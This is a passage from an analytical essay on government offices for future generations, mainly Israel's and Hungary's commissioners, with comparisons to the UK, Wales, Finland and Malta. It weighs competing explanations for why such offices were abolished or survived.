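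John and MacAskill would begin with research institutes inside government that report on long-term trends and choose their own subjects. They would then add "futures assemblies" of 50 to 250 citizens, chosen by lot to serve for about two years, to advise the government on behalf of future generations. They would also require posterity impact statements for any bill with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years, and the statements' writers could not discount an effect merely because it is centuries away. They cite an earlier version of Bird's bill as a precedent for these statements.

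Their last proposal, which is far more radical, is an upper house of parliament devoted entirely to future generations, with members drawn by lot from the public and from eligible experts. No bill could become law without its consent. Members' pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out decades later, giving them a personal stake in the distant future.

John and MacAskill mention Israel and Hungary in only one sentence, to explain why they would start with the advisory reforms. They write that the two commissioners' fate suggests that institutions with a veto or similarly decisive powers are "currently too partisan to survive an election cycle". They cite only Jones and colleagues, so their chapter adds no independent evidence about either office. Their wording is also imprecise, because Israel's Commission survived the election of January 2003.

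Jones and colleagues and John and MacAskill draw different conclusions from the same cases. Jones and colleagues rejected Read's third house because they thought a body with a veto could not last. John and MacAskill want a house with a comparable veto, but over "the coming decades and centuries", after modest reforms have prepared for it. They say it would need a culture more concerned with the long term than any modern nation has. On this view, Israel and Hungary gave their offices power too early, and a strong office might survive later. Neither case can test that idea, because neither country had spent years building weaker institutions for future generations before creating its commissioner.

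### How well the two mandates fit technological catastrophe

These researchers want institutions that can deal with catastrophe, and neither office was well suited to that work. Israel's Commission came closer in its formal remit, which included science and technology. Jones and colleagues call the remarks on genetics and new technology in the explanatory notes the closest reference to existential risk in any of their six cases. They also list a catch-all field, "any other matter considered relevant", but Shoham and Lamay regarded defence and foreign affairs as outside the Commission's work.

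That left out any military use of biotechnology or AI, as well as nuclear war, one of the main risks in the paper. Ministers could withhold documents on security grounds, so Shoham would have had little chance of learning about a dangerous weapons programme, let alone commenting on it.

Hungary's mandate was narrower, since the law limited Fülöp to the environment. It covered catastrophic climate change and might have covered an engineered organism that threatened nature. It would not have covered a dangerous AI system unless the system damaged the environment. Since 2012 the deputy has had a broader task that could cover such a system, but he cannot open an investigation into it.

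Jones and colleagues want future mandates to name technological risk because, they write, every body they studied except Israel's considered only environmental risks. This contradicts their own case studies, in which they report that Finland's committee must cover the effects of technological development on society, and that Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, a think tank in the prime minister's office, studied the effects of automation on workers.

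Neither commissioner is known to have worked on the risk of a technological catastrophe. Their closest work was Shoham's inquiry into genetic experiments on people and Fülöp's research project on climate and energy policy. The two men made enemies in disputes over matters such as budgets, pollution and building permits, where the harm was fairly certain and close at hand. It would be harder to persuade a government to pay now to prevent an unlikely disaster.

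Jones and colleagues found that only one of the six bodies they studied had explicitly considered catastrophic or existential risks. They do not name it, but it was probably Singapore's centre, whose planning methods they praise for taking account of unlikely events with very large effects.

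## Why the offices did not last: competing explanations

Jones and colleagues put excessive power first among the reasons the Israeli and Hungarian offices ended. Other writers have blamed weak legal protection, a lack of public support, or short-termism. If the offices ended because they had too much power, a new one should start with limited powers, but if the cause was weak legal protection, it could start with strong powers, provided that parliament made it hard to abolish.

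### Too much power

Both commissioners made enemies through their work, which suggests that their offices had some influence. Knesset members complained of interference, and Shoham later recalled that criticism grew as the Commission became better known. Smith (2019) reports in *Enhancing the legitimacy of offices for future generations* that Fülöp had come into conflict with important financial backers of the Fidesz government.

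But neither man made much use of his strongest power. Shoham rarely threatened to delay a bill. According to Smith, Fülöp never used his power to suspend administrative decisions, because his staff was too small to sustain the work and he thought using it would make his office part of the government it was supposed to oversee. In Israel, the first bills to weaken or abolish the Commission also came soon after it opened, before Shoham could have obstructed much.

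The Hungarian reform affected all the specialised commissioners. Smith describes it as part of a new constitution intended to remove many of the checks on the state. Fidesz may well have disliked independent oversight in general, but that is no reason to think the future-generations office was too strong.

Britain closed a much weaker body at about the same time. The Labour government had set up the Sustainable Development Commission (SDC) in 2000, with what UK Parliament's *Embedding sustainable development across Government* (2011) calls "a watchdog and advisory role". The SDC reviewed departments' plans and often disagreed with government policy in public consultations, but it could not delay a decision or go to court.

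In July 2010 the new coalition's environment secretary, Caroline Spelman, withdrew her department's funding for the SDC from the end of the financial year. She said in a statement published by the department, Defra, that she would lead on sustainability herself and was not willing to delegate the task to an external body. A Defra press release presented the closure as one of many meant to reduce the number and cost of public bodies. The savings were small. BBC News' *UK government axes its sustainability watchdog* put the SDC's budget at £3 million and noted that, on the same day, the SDC published a report crediting green measures with saving Whitehall £60–70 million.

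Jonathon Porritt, a former chair of the SDC, did not believe the official reasons. The Ecologist's *Jonathon Porritt slams Government decision to scrap crucial watchdog* reports him saying that ministers did not want anyone independently auditing their record. Jones and colleagues also suspect that the SDC's criticism of the government contributed to its closure. If so, criticising ministers can be enough to put a body at risk, and removing its formal powers would not protect it.

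### Weak legal protection

The Israeli Commission rested on an ordinary statute, which a simple majority could repeal. The two-thirds rule that protected Hungary's Commissioner stopped offering protection in 2010, when one party alliance won two-thirds of the seats. Such rules can restrain a government with a narrow majority but do little against one with a two-thirds majority.

An act of parliament still seems to give an office some protection. *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?* (Rose 2024) compares eight independent offices, four of which have closed. Two of the eight had no act of parliament behind them, and both closed. One was France's Council for the Rights of Future Generations, which lasted from 1993 to 1995. The other was the SDC. By the end it was a company owned jointly by the UK's four governments, and Spelman could cripple it by withdrawing money. Jones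 and colleagues report that its closure showed people in Wales how fragile such a body is without legislation. Wales put its own commissioner into law in 2015.

Israel's Commission had a statute, but the vacancy stopped its work years before the repeal. Something similar happened in France after the council's president resigned in protest at nuclear weapons tests. The government never filled the posts again, although *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations* (Rose, 2024) points out that the council continued to exist on paper. A two-thirds requirement for repeal would not have helped either body. A rule that kept the old commissioner in office until a successor took over might have done more.

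A small budget can also weaken an office. Malta's Guardian of Future Generations had so little money in its first years that its members stepped down, after which the government increased its funding. Weak protection explains much about how governments can get rid of an office but very little about why they want to.

### Too little public backing

Smith thinks offices for future generations face three challenges to their democratic legitimacy. One is that they are unelected but try to constrain elected politicians. He answers with the French historian Pierre Rosanvallon's argument that parliaments sometimes create independent bodies because they recognise a fault in the political system, in this case short-termism. Such a body has "derivative legitimacy", because the parliament that created it can also abolish it. This defence is weaker for strongly entrenched offices, because the harder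 it is for elected members to abolish an office, the less plausibly it can claim their continuing consent.

Offices for future generations also lack natural defenders, because few lobby groups regard a general office for the future as essential to their cause. But people who benefit from present policies have good reason to oppose them.

The remaining challenge is that future people will have conflicting interests, and a single official has to judge which ones to put first. Some religiously orthodox politicians in Israel suspected Shoham of a secular bias. He replied that he wanted to leave future generations the widest possible range of choices. Smith finds this too abstract, because people disagree about which choices are worth keeping open.

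Smith's remedy is public participation. Voters' impatience is one cause of short-termism, but he argues that people think differently when they have time and a question that directs them to the long term. He favours deliberative mini-publics, such as citizens' assemblies. Organisers select members at random, usually with quotas for characteristics such as age and education. The members question experts and discuss the issue with the help of facilitators before making recommendations. An office could use such a group to set its priorities or judge complaints, and might gain public support by doing so.

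This is more a proposal than a finding, since none of the three offices he studied routinely used mini-publics. His closest British example is the Citizens Council at the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on treatments. He says the council's influence was rather limited.

At first sight, public backing seems to explain why the two offices fared differently. Israel's Commission was created from above and disappeared completely, while Hungary's office came out of a long campaign and survived as a deputy post. In the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Interview with new trustee Dr. Sándor Fülöp* (2016), Fülöp recalls an attempt to "totally eradicate" the office and credits the deputy post to support from hundreds of NGOs, religious organisations and some political forces.

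Smith, citing a 2017 interview, attributes the change of mind to politicians beginning to see protecting the environment and future generations as a nationalist cause. The general design of the reform may also explain much of the outcome, since the minorities commissioner became a deputy too.

Evidence from elsewhere is also mixed. According to Rose, public pressure did not play a major part in creating Malta's guardian, which has survived. Public support for Israel's Commission grew after it opened but did not save it. In Wales, a large public consultation preceded the 2015 law, and the first commissioner consulted 1,300 people about her plans. Yet the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026) found that public awareness of the law was low. The Welsh office had by then lasted ten years, so an office can evidently survive without being widely known. Its survival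 may depend more on organised supporters who will protest when a government threatens it.

### The bootstrap objection

The philosophers Michael Kates and Karsten Jensen doubt that democracies can create strong offices for future generations. Kates compares creating one to pulling oneself up by one's bootstraps, because politicians would have to overcome their short-termism to set up the institution meant to cure it. Jensen asks why a society that neglects future people would reform its democracy for their sake. Rose tests this objection together with an "inverted" version, in which parliaments may create strong offices but will abolish them once the offices interfere.

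Rose took his cases from his wider survey of countries that Freedom House rated as free, which found 25 bodies representing future generations. Nine were independent offices whose staff were chosen for their expertise. He left out one that was meant to be temporary and gave the remaining eight one point for each of 21 design features they had. The features covered their legal basis, their tools and their access to policymaking and the branches of government. He called an office strong if it rested on an act of parliament and had at least one tool that politicians could not ignore, such as a right to sue, a power to suspend a decision, or recommendations that require a reasoned reply.

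| Office | Years | Strength | Legal basis | Outcome by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, Commissioner | 2008–2011 | Strong (19 points) | Act, with a link to the constitution | Downgrade to deputy |
| Israel, Commissioner | 2001–2006 | Strong (15) | Act | Vacancy, then repeal |
| Wales, Commissioner | Since 2016 | Strong (12) | Act | Active |
| Hungary, deputy | Since 2012 | Weak (13) | Act and constitution | Active |
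| Canada, Commissioner of the Environment and Sustainable Development | Since 1996 | Weak | Act | Active |
| Malta, Guardian | Since 2012 | Weak | Act | Active |
| UK, SDC | 2000–2011 | Weak | No act | Closure |
| France, Council | 1993–1995 | Weak (6) | No act | Vacancy |

For the three strong offices, Rose also looked at five conditions that should make far-sighted reform easier: few governing parties, institutions open to change, economic growth, low unemployment, and a culture that values altruism and the environment. Wales met four when it created its commissioner, Hungary met one, and Israel met none. He concludes that countries can create strong offices even in unfavourable conditions, contrary to the bootstrap objection.

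This is a fair answer to the claim that such offices are impossible, but a weaker one to the claim that short-termism usually prevents them, because, as Rose acknowledges, nobody knows how many proposals have failed. Growth and unemployment are also rather indirect measures of how short-sighted politicians are. Israel's law passed with hardly any public discussion, so Knesset members may have voted for it without expecting the office to cause them much trouble.

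The inverted objection fits the evidence better, since the two strongest offices both closed. But the weakest office also closed, which the objection does not explain. Rose concludes that an office has the best chance of lasting if it has medium strength, a firm legal basis, and a relationship with politicians in which each side partly depends on the other.

His scores support this only modestly. Hungary's deputy has more points than the Welsh commissioner but counts as weak, because he has no tool that politicians must respond to. Malta's guardian scores the same as the SDC, and only one of them closed. Israel's rating depends on treating the delay power as a suspensive veto, although under the statute the committee chair decided how long any delay lasted. Without that veto, the Commission might not count as strong, and Hungary's would then be the only strong office that closed.

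### Finland and Wales

Finland's Committee for the Future is the usual example of a weak body that lasts. Parliament created it in 1993. Its 17 members are all members of parliament, and the parties hold seats in proportion to their strength. The committee chooses most of its own subjects and responds to the government's report on the future, which appears every four years. It has little formal power over legislation and cannot act on complaints from the public.

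Jones and colleagues found that Finland's Committee for the Future influenced parliament's agenda and that governments tended to adopt its responses. In 2018 it was the oldest of the six bodies they studied. They credit its survival partly to its limited power, but it also had support from all parties and the public from the start, and Finland already had a tradition of research on the future. Its members are also politicians, so nobody can object that they are unelected. Any of these differences from the Israeli and Hungarian offices might explain why it lasted.

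The Welsh commissioner is a closer comparison. Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner for seven years. According to Minnis (2026), in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, the commissioner advises the public bodies that fall under the law, now 55, and reviews how well they take account of the long term. These bodies must take "all reasonable steps" to follow any recommendations, so Jones and colleagues slightly overstated the duty when they called the recommendations binding. The commissioner has no special role in lawmaking, unlike Shoham, and cannot bring a case over a breach of the law, as Fülöp could.

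Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, reviewed the Welsh Government in 2022, and the government did not retaliate. In March 2026 a minister praised the office in a written answer to the Senedd (2026), the Welsh parliament, and said the review had led directly to an internal reform plan. This suggests that governments do not always attack an office that scrutinises them, at least when the governing party created the office and remains in power.

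The complaint in Wales is that the office is too weak. Witnesses repeatedly told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that the law lacked "teeth". By then commissioners had used their power of formal review only twice, and an accounting problem was preventing the office from setting aside money for more reviews. Future Generations Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026) shows that it has since taken up another. The committee asked the next government to consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges, and suggested that the Senedd, rather than ministers, should appoint the commissioner and fund the office. These proposals came after ten years, and are much like what Jones and colleagues had hoped would happen with bodies that start weak.

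The government that had supported the Welsh office lost power in May 2026, when Plaid Cymru won 43 of the 96 seats and prepared to lead the first Welsh Government without a Labour first minister (Markson, 2026). The commissioner, Derek Walker, was still in post in July (Future Generations Wales, *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026*, 2026). He has publicly warned against taking Wales "backwards" ahead of an announcement about the M4 motorway (Future Generations Wales, *Don't take Wales backwards, warns Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, Derek Walker*).

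### What would tell the explanations apart

Eight offices are too few to settle the question. In Rose's comparison, two of the three strong offices closed, and so did two of the five weak ones. If the four closures had been random, at least two of the strong offices would have been among them half the time. The evidence that legal basis mattered is slightly stronger, because both offices without an act of parliament closed, which would happen by chance about one time in five.

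The possible causes also occurred together, and no two of these cases differ in only one respect. All four closures happened close to a change of government. Hungary's Commissioner had the greatest formal power and a strong campaign behind him, but he also faced a government that could rewrite the constitution. Israel's Commission had a strong rating, but it rested on an ordinary statute and had no public campaign behind it.

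Some of the survivors had faced little test when Rose counted them, because the Welsh commissioner and Hungary's deputy had never been through a change of governing party. Both went through one in spring 2026, and it is too early to say how they will fare. There are also few strong offices to study. Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues (2026) find in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* that most dedicated institutions of this kind rely on advocacy, reporting and bringing people together, and have little binding authority.

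Comparing public bodies within one country would help test these explanations, because the bodies face the same government at the same time. Defra had around 90 public bodies in 2010 and announced changes to more than 30. If the ones that had criticised ministers fared worse than equally expensive ones that had not, Porritt's explanation would look stronger. Hungary's other specialised commissioners allow a similar comparison.

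Private records of the decisions would also help, especially on why Israel's Speaker never started the search for a successor and how Fidesz settled on deputies. If the commissioners' power was the cause, the records should show politicians discussing particular cases in which a commissioner had obstructed them. They should show that politicians expected little protest if the cause was weak public backing. Testing the bootstrap objection properly would require a list of the proposals that parliaments rejected or ignored, including how much power each would have given the proposed office.

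Wales may eventually provide the best evidence. If the Senedd let the commissioner go to court, his power would increase while the office's legal basis and public standing stayed much the same. An attempt to abolish the office soon afterwards, under the same government, would be good evidence that power was the problem. If the office kept the new power through another change of government, the case for starting with a weak office and adding powers later would be much stronger.
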